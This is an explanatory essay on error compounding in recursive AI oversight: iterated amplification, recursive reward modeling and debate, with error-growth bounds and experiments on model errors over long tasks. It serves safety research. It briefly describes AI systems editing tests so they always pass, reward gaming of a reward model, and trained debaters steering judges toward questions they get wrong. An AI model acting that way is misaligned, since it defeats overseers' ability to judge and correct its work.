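# How Errors Compound in Iterated Amplification, Recursive Reward Modeling and Debate

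## How recursive oversight works and where errors enter

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that a person cannot judge as a whole. These methods split a hard judgment into easier ones, split any that are still too hard, and use the answers to reach an overall verdict. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed the three best-known versions in 2018: iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate. Each relies on many small judgments, any of which can be wrong. Whether the final verdict is reliable depends on how far these errors spread from smaller judgments to larger ones.

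Such methods are needed because training an AI system requires a signal that separates good work from bad. A program can supply that signal for Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, where a person can neither do the work well nor take in enough of it to grade it. One could build the system and see how well it works, but each data point would take about ten years.

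Code review is a milder case, and it is already under strain. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of significant lines per human-landed change rose by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Having AI do some of the reviewing may not be enough by itself. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports that, in a survey with 2,590 answers at a large software company, people who used AI for review did not report less difficulty in keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded reviewers may also be the keenest users of AI. More reading time would not fully solve the problem either, because a judge may be unable to tell from reading code whether or how it will run, as the UK government's AI Security Institute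 (AISI) points out.

### A tree of questions

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten the login system of a web service, a change of 6,000 lines, and a reviewer must decide whether it is safe to merge into the live program. Nobody can decide that by reading the code from top to bottom, but the reviewer can ask three narrower questions: whether the new code does what was requested, whether everything that worked before still works, and whether the change keeps attackers out.

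These questions are still too big. "Does the change keep attackers out?" splits into whether the code turns away anyone without a valid password, whether it refuses old login sessions, and whether it keeps passwords out of the logs. The question about old sessions splits again into whether the server deletes a session at logout, whether a new password cancels open sessions, and whether the code checks a session's expiry date before accepting it. A competent person can answer the last question yes or no by reading about a dozen lines of code.

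The result is a decomposition tree. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines the tree's parts exactly. The root is the original question. The depth d is the number of levels of splitting, and the width q is the number of subquestions per split. Both are three here. A leaf is a question that a single judgment settles. The judge may be a person or a model standing in for one, and theory papers treat the judge as a "human-judgment oracle", which takes a question and returns yes or no. A full tree has qᵈ leaves, which is 27 for the login change and 10,000 for a tree of width 10 and depth 4.

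An aggregator combines the answers to subquestions into an answer to the question above them. Li and colleagues require the combined answer to be correct whenever all the subanswers are correct. For the login change, the natural aggregator is "all must be true", since an attacker needs only one vulnerability. Other questions suit a majority vote. Li and colleagues give the example of a statistical assumption that one would accept if most of the correct papers in a field supported it. Under "all must be true", a single wrong subanswer can change the verdict, whereas a majority vote with a wide margin gives the same verdict despite several wrong subanswers.

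### Iterated amplification

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes a thought experiment. In one step of amplification, you have 15 minutes for a task but can hand parts of it to 100 very fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each by their own clocks. In the next step, every copy gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. Iterated amplification trains a model to stand in for the copies, with the aim of getting the same effect as this growing crowd.

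In the amplification step of each cycle, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the same answers directly, without the person or the copies. This model replaces the old one and the cycle starts again. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes the cycle as replacing the model A with Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is the person.

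For the login change, training would start at the leaves, where the first model learns from people to answer questions about a dozen lines of code. In the next cycle, the reviewer takes the question "does the code refuse old sessions?", gives its three subquestions to copies of that model and combines the answers. A second model then learns to answer the session question directly. A third learns to answer whether the change keeps attackers out, and a fourth whether it is safe to merge. Each cycle splits a question at most once, and repeating the cycle makes the tree deeper. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave a similar description in an interview with Filan (2021). She said that a model that imitates a person working with an earlier model is imitating a tree of depth two, and that further rounds make the tree deeper.

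The actual procedure of Christiano and colleagues has an extra part, because human time is expensive. They run four processes side by side:

1. A person answers sampled questions with the model's help, and the system records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. A second model, the "human predictor", learns from these records to split questions and combine answers as the person did.
3. The human predictor takes the person's place and works with the main model to produce many more pairs of questions and answers.
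4. The main model learns from those pairs.

At first the main model answers at random and the person has to ignore it. It then learns the simple answers that a person can give unaided, which makes it a slightly useful helper, so the person's next answers are slightly better. The helpers do not have to be efficient, as long as the person does better with them than one copy of the model does alone.

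OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the two assumptions that recursive oversight depends on. A person can identify clear smaller parts within a piece of the task, and can do very small instances of the task. Neither assumption requires anyone to see the whole task. Christiano and colleagues have in mind questions about a hundred-page design document, where the person splits each question after looking at only small parts of the document. The same would apply to 6,000 lines of code.

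### Recursive reward modeling

Amplification trains a model to imitate answers, whereas recursive reward modeling trains it to earn a high score, and people split up the evaluation of its work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling. In plain reward modeling, a user rates what an agent has done, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the agent learns by trial and error to do whatever the reward model scores highly. This relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. For example, a user who couldn't write a good login system may still recognise one.

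A user can't evaluate a change of 6,000 lines unaided, so recursive reward modeling trains agents to help. The user first trains an agent on a task that a person can evaluate alone, such as summarising what one file of code does. This agent helps the user rate a more capable agent on a harder task, and that agent helps rate the next. When the user rates the agent that writes whole login systems, trained assistants list the functions that the change touches, check whether each old feature still works and look for ways to break in. The user reads their reports and gives a rating, which trains the reward model. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. The user relies on assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters, instead of reading every draft.

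The recursion makes progress only if the assistants' tasks are simpler and narrower than the task under evaluation. Leike and colleagues regard their scheme as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling where Christiano and colleagues use imitation. As the hierarchy grows, the user does a smaller share of the checking and takes more of it on trust.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that avoids examining most of the tree. Two AI systems see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. In the login case, Alice says that the change is safe to merge. Bob replies that it accepts old sessions. Alice points to the code that checks the expiry date, and Bob answers that it compares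 the wrong two dates and quotes the line. The judge now has to read only that line, and the debate has followed a single path from the root to a leaf instead of visiting all 27 leaves. If both debaters know the tree well and Bob always heads for the weakest point, a path that ends at a sound leaf is evidence that the rest is sound too. Irving and colleagues support the design with an analogy to complexity theory, but its usefulness depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. Unlike amplification, where an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, debate relies on answers from a debater with a stake in the verdict.

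### Where an error can enter

The reviewer reads the dozen lines about expiry dates and approves them, although they compare the wrong dates. This is a leaf error, and ε is its probability. Recursive oversight is meant to make such errors rare by making the questions easy, but some questions stay hard no matter how finely one splits them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object that the existing protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They argue that many research subtasks still require judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much evidence a given experiment provides about a different system. Splitting can still help as long as every piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not known how often that holds.

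A verdict can also be wrong when every leaf is right, because nobody asked the question that mattered. OpenAI's example of a good split divides defending a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A hurried person would leave out the interaction, and someone who has seen only parts of the network may not know that there is one. In the login tree, the missing question might be about the old password-reset page, which the agent did not change but which now issues sessions under the new rules.

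Such a gap does more damage in training than in a single review. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the work, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction. They suggest having one agent propose the list of subquestions and another look for omissions, which helps only to the extent that the second agent can spot what is missing. A subquestion can also be misleading. Asking "Do all the tests pass?" won't reveal whether old features still work if the agent has edited the tests so that they always pass, and Li and colleagues note that AI systems do find this trick in badly configured training. Their definitions exclude bad splits by assuming that people can easily verify that correct subanswers guarantee a correct answer. Theorems built on such definitions cover errors inside a sound tree of subquestions, but not how to build one.

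The combining step can fail separately, with probability δ. Someone may take a majority vote where every item had to hold, or weigh the items badly. In Christiano and colleagues' transit example, the person who combines the subanswers has to weigh cost against usefulness, and no fact determines how much usefulness justifies a given cost. A subtler error is counting the same evidence twice. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe. The papers are reassuring if treated as independent, but they are much weaker evidence if all ten rest on the same doubtful theory of how such systems behave. Ten passing test suites have the same weakness if they all ran against the same simulated database.

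Training adds errors that no person made. A distilled model only approximates the answers it learned from, and in the setup of Christiano and colleagues the human predictor is itself an approximation of the person. The training questions must also cover the subquestions that will come up later, or the model will get kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. These errors are hard to trace because training discards the tree of subquestions. The finished model may reach its answers differently, so there is no wrong subanswer to go back to. In recursive reward modeling, the agent searches for high scores and can find flawed work that the reward model overrates. Leike and colleagues call this reward gaming and concede that it may be the greatest weakness of their approach. Debate depends on training too because, as Barnes told Filan, a win for Alice means something only if Bob was good enough to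 raise the relevant criticisms.

The distribution of errors also matters. A random error varies between attempts, so asking again can help. For example, a tired reviewer might miss a wrong date on Tuesday but catch it on Wednesday. A systematic error recurs whenever the judge meets a certain kind of question, so asking again only repeats it. An adversarially chosen error occurs because a trained system has steered the judge to a question that the judge gets wrong.

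Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in this kind of oversight. Measuring how often judges err and planning for that rate, the most natural safeguard, is unreliable in the adversarial case. An AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains that judges may err on only a small fraction of ordinary questions, but trained debaters bring them unusual ones, and debates may end on questions that fall mostly within that fraction. A low error rate measured beforehand therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in debate. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem even without debate, because training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

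In 2018, Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent it helps to train, or whether the training process can dampen them. They argued that if the growth of errors has a limit, one could justify trusting the whole hierarchy step by step, as in a proof by induction. A reviewer could always gain some safety by checking all 10,000 leaves of a large tree several times, but then the method would save very little work. We therefore need to know whether the final answer stays reliable as the tree grows deeper, and how many judgments and how much computation that takes.

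## How errors grow with the depth of a decomposition

### When every judgment must be right

The arithmetic is simplest when the root is right only if every leaf is right. Suppose the judge errs on each of N leaves independently with probability ε. Then all N judgments are right with probability (1−ε)ᴺ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this formula for chains of reasoning steps, along with the upper bound e^(−εN), which is close when ε is small. Since N = qᵈ in a full tree, each extra level multiplies the exponent by q.

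In a tree of width 10 and depth 3, a judge who errs on one leaf in 1,000 gets all 1,000 leaves right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the root is wrong 63% of the time. With the same judge, the 27-leaf login review has a root error of only 2.7%. A fourth level gives the wider tree 10,000 leaves, and the judge gets them all right about once in 22,000 attempts. To keep the root error of the 1,000-leaf tree at 1%, the judge must err on only one leaf in 100,000, and each further level requires an error rate ten times lower.

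These are false-alarm rates. If the login change is sound, the right answer at every leaf is yes, and one mistaken no is enough to reject it. If the change has exactly one flaw, the reviewer approves it only by missing the flaw at that leaf, which happens at most 0.1% of the time. At depth 3, an approval is therefore still strong evidence that the work is sound, because sound work is approved 37% of the time and flawed work almost never is. At depth 4, the reviewer rejects almost all work, sound or flawed, so a model can learn almost nothing from its verdicts. The low rate of missed flaws assumes that training has not moved the flaws to leaves where the judge always errs.

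### The stability of a combining step

The 63% also assumes that errors are independent. With the same 1,000 leaves, all of which deserve a yes, and the same error rate of 0.1% per leaf, the root is always wrong if the errors never coincide, because every review then contains exactly one wrong leaf. If the errors all coincide, because the judge is too tired on one review in 1,000 to get any leaf right, the root is wrong only 0.1% of the time. We can therefore infer very little about the root from how often a judge errs on single leaves. A guarantee has to cover the worst pattern of errors or rest on some knowledge of the pattern.

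*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a worst-case guarantee for a single combining step. The step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors depend on one another. An earlier preprint stated the condition in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition limits only how often each subanswer is wrong, taken by itself. The smallest ρ that works is the fractional block sensitivity of the aggregator, a quantity from complexity theory that one can compute with a linear program.

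If the rule is "all must be true" and the correct subanswers are all "true", ρ equals q. The combined answer is wrong only if at least one subanswer is wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the q individual error probabilities, qε. The factor can't be smaller than q, because if exactly one subanswer, picked at random, is wrong each time, each is wrong with probability 1/q but the combined answer is always wrong. The value of ρ depends on the correct subanswers as well as the rule. If one of them is "false", ρ drops to 1, because the combined answer can then be wrong only if that subanswer is wrong.

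For a majority vote, the margin decides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies find effective. Say there are 600 studies, 400 of them favourable. Overturning the majority takes errors in at least 100 of those 400, if we count a tie as an overturned result, and errors in the other 200 only push the vote back the other way. The expected number of errors among the 400 is at most 400ε, so the chance of 100 or more at once is at most 400ε/100 = 4ε. Hence ρ = 4, and it would be 4 with 60 studies or 60,000. (The rule here is a simple majority in which two-thirds of the inputs happen to be true, not a rule that requires two-thirds.)

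In a large vote where a share s of the subanswers is true, the same reasoning gives ρ = s/(s − ½), so ρ is 11 at 55% support and 2 when the vote is unanimous. Li and colleagues give the extreme case of a claim that 50 of 99 papers support. A single error overturns that result and ρ is 50, so this majority vote is about as fragile as "all must be true".

### A bound for the whole tree

Applying the definition level by level gives a bound on the root error. Let eₖ be the highest error rate of any answer k levels above the leaves, so that e₀ = ε. An answer at level k can be wrong because of its subanswers, with probability at most ρeₖ₋₁, or because the combining step itself went wrong, with probability at most δ. One level therefore gives at most ρε + δ, two levels give ρ²ε + ρδ + δ, and d levels give

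root error ≤ ρᵈε + δ(1 + ρ + … + ρᵈ⁻¹).

This follows easily from the definition and is not a published theorem. It requires a sound tree of subquestions in which every combining step is ρ-stable.

With ρ = 4, the tree of width 10 and depth 3 has a root error of at most 64 × 0.1% = 6.4% when combining never fails. Compare the "all must be true" tree with the same judge:

| Depth | Leaves | "All must be true", independent errors | ρ = 4, any pattern of errors |
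|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% | at most 0.4% |
| 2 | 100 | 9.5% | at most 1.6% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 63% | at most 6.4% |
| 4 | 10,000 | over 99.99% | at most 25.6% |
| 5 | 100,000 | practically 100% | no guarantee |

Stable combining steps therefore allow a level or two more of decomposition but do not stop errors from growing, and mistakes in combining add to that growth. If a person weighs the subanswers wrongly 1% of the time, the depth-3 bound rises by 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 percentage points, to 27.4%. The lowest combining step adds 16 times as much to the bound as the top one, because its errors pass through two more steps that can each multiply them by four.

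Splitting each question into fewer parts can lower ρ without reducing the total growth in errors, because the decomposition becomes deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the natural way to check a long computation, which is to divide the record of its steps in half and keep halving until each part is a single step. Each split is an "all must be true" over two parts, so ρ is only 2. But 1,024 steps take ten rounds of halving, so errors can grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the same as if all the steps were checked in a single list. The important quantity is how far ρ falls below q. For a majority vote over 99 papers with a two-thirds margin, ρ is about 4, compared with 99 for exhaustive checking.

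Li and colleagues prove the multiplication from level to level. If every combining step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two leaves ask the same question, a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ. They use this to prove a lower bound on the resources debate requires. Consider a three-level tree in which each step takes a majority vote over many answers, two-thirds of which support the conclusion. The worst arrangement of errors corrupts a quarter of the supporting answers at each level, so the root is wrong every time even though only one in 64 of the supporting leaves is corrupted.

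### When errors stop growing

If an answer depends on its subanswers at all, ρ is at least 1, because the subanswers that matter may all be wrong at once. Errors that depend on one another in an unknown way are therefore not guaranteed to shrink as subanswers are combined, although independent errors can.

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no question, and each errs independently with probability x. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3x²(1−x) + x³, which simplifies to 3x² − 2x³. For x = 10% that is 2.8%. Suppose also that whoever counts the votes reports the opposite of the majority with probability δ. The result is wrong if the majority is wrong and the count is right, or the other way round, so its error rate is

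x′ = δ + (1 − 2δ)(3x² − 2x³).

Three independent results of this kind can feed into another vote, and so on up the tree. With δ = 1% and judges who err 10% of the time, the error falls to 3.7% after one level, 1.4% after two, 1.06% after three and 1.03% after four, where it stays at any greater depth. With judges who err only 0.1% of the time, the error rises to the same 1.03%. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the last count, which no later vote can correct.

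The mathematician John von Neumann derived this recursion in *Probabilistic Logics*, lectures published in 1956 about how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. He found the level at which the error settles by setting x′ equal to x. One solution is always x = ½, a coin toss. The lower of the other two is

x = ½(1 − √((1 − 6δ)/(1 − 2δ))),

and it exists below ½ only if δ is less than 1/6. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gets the same threshold more quickly. Dividing out the solution x = ½ leaves a quadratic equation, whose discriminant is positive exactly when δ < 1/6. Above the threshold every vote makes matters worse, and the error climbs towards 50% however good the judges were at the start. Just below it, votes hold the error at a level that few people would accept. At δ = 8% the error settles near 11%, and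 at 15% near 31%.

Von Neumann's threshold applied to one device, the three-way vote. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the threshold is no higher for tree-shaped circuits, which they call formulas, built from three-input components of any kind. If each component fails independently with probability δ, such circuits can perform every computation with error below a single fixed level under 50% when δ is less than 1/6, but not when δ is 1/6 or more. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to components with any odd number of inputs. The threshold is 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven, and it approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows.

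The 1/6 figure is also a best case because Hajek and Weller's positive result holds for components that are "reliably unreliable", meaning that each fails with exactly the same known probability. If δ is only an upper limit on the failure rate, the known constructions work up to about 8.4%. This lower figure is the relevant one for oversight because nobody knows the exact rate at which a person miscombines subanswers.

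### Why correction needs redundancy and independence

A vote corrects errors only among answers to the same question. The three subquestions about old login sessions cover different things, so letting two answers outvote the one that revealed a problem would defeat the purpose of asking that subquestion. To use the recursion in a decomposition tree, one has to get several answers to each subquestion and take a vote on them before combining the results.

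Von Neumann faced the same difficulty because his machines had to compute as well as limit errors. In his rigorous construction, ordinary computing steps alternate with three-way votes. The votes don't protect the ordinary steps, so he assumed the worst case, in which the errors of a step's three inputs add up. The error then stays bounded only if each component fails less than 0.73% of the time, a far stricter limit than 1/6. A component error of 0.41% leads to a final error of 2%. The number of components roughly triples with each level of depth, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

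The demand is stricter still for wide splits. Suppose ten items must all hold at each step, and three independent answers to each item go to a vote. If each vote and each combining step fails with probability δ, the next answer's error is at most 11δ + 30x², where x is the error of each incoming answer. This bound can level off as depth grows only if δ is below 1/1,320, or about 0.08%. The calculation adds up errors pessimistically, so a somewhat higher δ might be tolerable, but people who weigh evidence against each other's reports are unlikely to get close to that rate.

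In a tree of fixed depth, a little redundancy at the leaves can be enough to keep the root error low. Asking three judges about every leaf of the 1,000-leaf tree takes 3,000 judgments. If the judges err independently and combining never fails, the error per leaf drops from 0.1% to 0.0003%, and the root error drops from 63% to 0.3%. If the judges instead always err on the same leaves, the root error stays at 63%.

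Voting can also make errors worse if they fall in the wrong places. Ten levels of three-way votes rest on 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves. Corrupting two branches of three at each level overturns the root, and this takes only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, or 1.7% of the total. A unanimous three-way vote has stability ρ = 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. A leaf error of 1% can therefore become a root error of 58% if the errors are placed in the worst way, whereas independent errors of the same size would almost disappear after three or four levels.

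Correlation therefore has opposite effects under the two rules. Clustered errors make fewer verdicts wrong than scattered ones when every subanswer must be true, but they are more dangerous when the subanswers go to a vote, because scattered errors are usually outvoted. An overseer can't tell which rule is safer from the judge's average error rate alone.

### Whether language models' errors fit the formulas

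The exponential formula has also been used to argue against language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so if each token has some chance of making the whole output wrong, long outputs should almost never be correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct output halves about every 70 tokens, and with 0.1% it halves about every 700. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the argument's three assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a wrong step can never be corrected.

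The last assumption affects the result most. Suppose a process that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a process that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. In the long run it is off track for a fraction e/(e + r) of the time. With e = 1% and r = 20%, that is just under 5%, however long the process runs. With the same e, the exponential formula gives a 0.004% chance of 1,000 steps without an error. Both figures can hold because a run can contain many errors and still end in the right place. Von Neumann's lectures contain the most pessimistic case of recovery, a memory cell that only a second accidental error can restore. There r equals e, so in the long run the cell's content is right only half the time.

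Miranda proposes to test which model fits better by plotting success against length for systems that work with a strict checker, such as the one built into the proof language Lean. A checker lets the system discard a bad step and try again. The post reports no results from this test.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors develop over a long task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out a known procedure. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. At first, they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

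All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect start. Accuracy on single turns in fact fell as the task went on.

Accuracy may have fallen either because the model handled longer text less well or because its earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was below its starting value, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.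 Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a fully correct record, but they too did worse when the record contained many mistakes.

By contrast, Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong record as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations: reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in front of them, or the models may ignore their old answers, which their written reasoning does not mention. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. With an accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the exponential formula, these figures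 correspond to error rates of about 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.19% per step. These were the leading models of 2025, and their exact figures matter less today than the general result that a small difference in error rate per step makes a large difference in the length of task a model can complete.

Self-conditioning can't lower the chance of a run with no errors, because that chance depends only on how often the model errs when it has made no errors so far. It does make recovery less likely after an error, which brings the process closer to the assumption that errors are permanent. If the error rate rises even when the model has made no errors, the chance of a run with no errors falls more steeply than the exponential formula predicts.

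*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models such a rise with an error rate that grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken. With the values it uses, the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, so even a model whose error rate started at zero would have less than a 50% chance of completing 40 steps without an error. The paper's bound uses error rates conditional on all earlier steps being correct, so it doesn't need to assume that errors are independent. Its measurements are also consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that one error makes the next more likely.

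Adding numbers is an artificial task that gives the model no outside sign that the total is wrong, but practical work often provides one. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent AI systems. The error typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover from mistakes, but it does show that contrary evidence doesn't guarantee recovery. Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they told models to recheck the total at every turn. One family of models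 improved at first and then ran out of room for text, and the reasoning models made new mistakes in the recheck.

A decomposition tree avoids part of the problem. In amplification, the copy of the model working on one branch need not see mistakes made in another. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest this helps, since accuracy improved considerably when they showed the model only its most recent turns. But the person or model that combines the subanswers still sees all of them, including the wrong ones.

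Fresh copies do not err independently, however. Sinha and colleagues also had a Gemma3 model answer each turn many times and took the majority answer. This brought only a marginal improvement. If the errors had been independent and each answer usually right, the vote should have removed most of them, as in von Neumann's recursion. The samples may have shared misreadings, or they may all have started from a total that was already wrong. In either case the copies would err together, and more votes of the same kind would not help.

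## Loss of reliability over rounds of amplification, and correction by voting

In iterated amplification, errors pass from one training round to the next. In each round, a person and several copies of the model produce answers together, and a new model learns from those answers. If one copy's mistake makes an answer wrong, the new model learns the wrong answer. The next round then uses several copies of this less reliable model.

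Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, illustrated the problem in 2016 with a combination of decisions that fails 10% of the time. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives the premises: ten decisions are combined, each goes wrong 1% of the time, and any single failure ruins the combination. If failures are independent, the combination fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

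A model that reproduces this system faithfully also fails 9.6% of the time. Ten copies working together fail 63% of the time, and after a third round the failure rate is over 99.99%. Christiano warned that the failure rate can approach 1 within several rounds even if it starts extremely small. With ten decisions per round, a first model that fails once in a million decisions leads to a failure rate of 63% after six rounds. Errors grow as they do in an "all must be true" tree of width 10, with each round of training corresponding to one level of the tree.

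By a failure, Christiano meant something worse than a wrong answer. In his model, each copy tries to do what its user wants with probability 1 − ε, whatever the question, and acts as an adversary with probability ε. One failure can then ruin the whole combination because an adversary who controls a single subanswer will choose the most damaging one. (He treated models that fail predictably on particular questions as a separate problem, security amplification.)

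### What distillation adds

So far the new model has copied its teacher perfectly. Suppose instead that it introduces a mistake of its own with probability η. If all q answers from the old model must be right, the bound for a decomposition tree applies, with q in place of ρ and η in place of δ. After n rounds, starting from an error rate e₀, the error is at most

qⁿe₀ + η(1 + q + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

With q = 10 and η = 0.1%, the error can reach 0.1% after one round, 1.1% after two and 11.1% after three, even if the first model is perfect.

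Distillation can also remove errors. If a teacher answers a question correctly 90% of the time and makes a different mistake each time it is wrong, a student that learns the teacher's most frequent answer will be right. But if the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, the student will learn that answer.

The experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018 give some evidence about distillation error. They trained a model on five small algorithmic tasks:

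- finding where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items
- working out the value of one variable in a list of 64 assignments
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point

All five tasks have direct solutions, which OpenAI said the researchers pretended not to know. A short program split the questions in place of a person. For example, to find where an item is after 40 shuffles, it asks where the item is after 20, and then where an item in that position ends up after another 20. Questions about a single shuffle always get the correct answer immediately. A question about 32 or more shuffles takes five rounds of halving.

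The model learned all five tasks, using modestly more training steps than a model trained on correct answers and about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

On the shuffling task, the researchers also measured accuracy at each depth. The student was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than the student was one level below, because it needed several correct answers from the student. Errors therefore grew through both distillation and amplification, as expected, but not by much. Splitting in two is a mild test because it can at most double the error rate at each level. If distillation added an error of 0.1% per level, the total over five levels would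 be at most 3.1%.

Some of the decompositions also included error correction. If subanswers contradicted each other, the program could return a question mark instead of a guess. In the network task, the program got two suggestions for the first point on a route, checked that each was directly linked to the start, and if both were, kept the one closer to the destination. Such checks are easy to write for a network, but a question such as whether a piece of evidence is convincing may have no equivalent check.

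The experiments could not show how human error spreads, because the program never split a question wrongly and the simplest questions always got correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it.

### Learning from rewards instead of answers

An agent that imitates its overseer takes disastrous actions as often as the overseer does, but an agent that learns from the overseer's scores may not. Christiano observed that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only 0.01. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and a good action deserves 0.9 and a disastrous one 0. Even if the overseer gives the good action 0 and the disastrous one 1 whenever it fails, the good action still averages 0.891 and the disastrous one 0.01. An agent that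 maximises its average score will therefore always choose the good action.

This protection still works when errors grow somewhat. An overseer that combines ten such judgments fails 9.6% of the time, but the good action still averages at least 0.81 and the disastrous one at most 0.10. The new agent can therefore be much more reliable than its overseer, and the next round can start from a low failure rate. Christiano saw this as a form of error correction already built into reinforcement learning. He added that training never finds exactly the best behaviour, so some chance of a bad decision remains, and later rounds can multiply it.

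Using the averages also assumes that the overseer's failures are spread evenly across all actions. An action that the overseer always overrates can still have the highest average score, which again allows reward gaming.

### A vote among three agents

For agents that learn by imitation, Christiano proposed an explicit correction step, which he called reliability amplification. In its simplest form, for a single decision, it works as follows:

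1. Draw three agents at random from the current model.
2. Let them discuss the question, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Carry out the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

With a failure rate of 1%, all three agents are good in 97% of cases. In 0.03% of cases at least two are bad, and the vote can't help. In the remaining 2.9%, one agent is bad and two are good. Picking one of the three proposals at random would select the bad one a third of the time, leaving the overall failure rate at 1%. The vote improves on this only if good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance.

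If they always can, the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.03%. In general it falls from ε to about 3ε², as in von Neumann's three-way vote. Christiano writes this best case as O(ε²), meaning at most a constant times ε². If a single bad agent's proposal still wins one time in five, the failure rate falls only to 0.6%. Further votes among groups of agents could lower it again, but each layer triples the number of agents.

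The failure rate also depends on where the vote takes place. Suppose a system produces three complete answers, each combining ten decisions that fail 1% of the time. Each answer fails 9.6% of the time, so at least two of the three fail 2.6% of the time. If the system instead takes a three-way vote on each decision and then combines the ten results, the failure rate is 0.3%. Both methods use 30 decisions. Christiano's code voted first and split questions afterwards.

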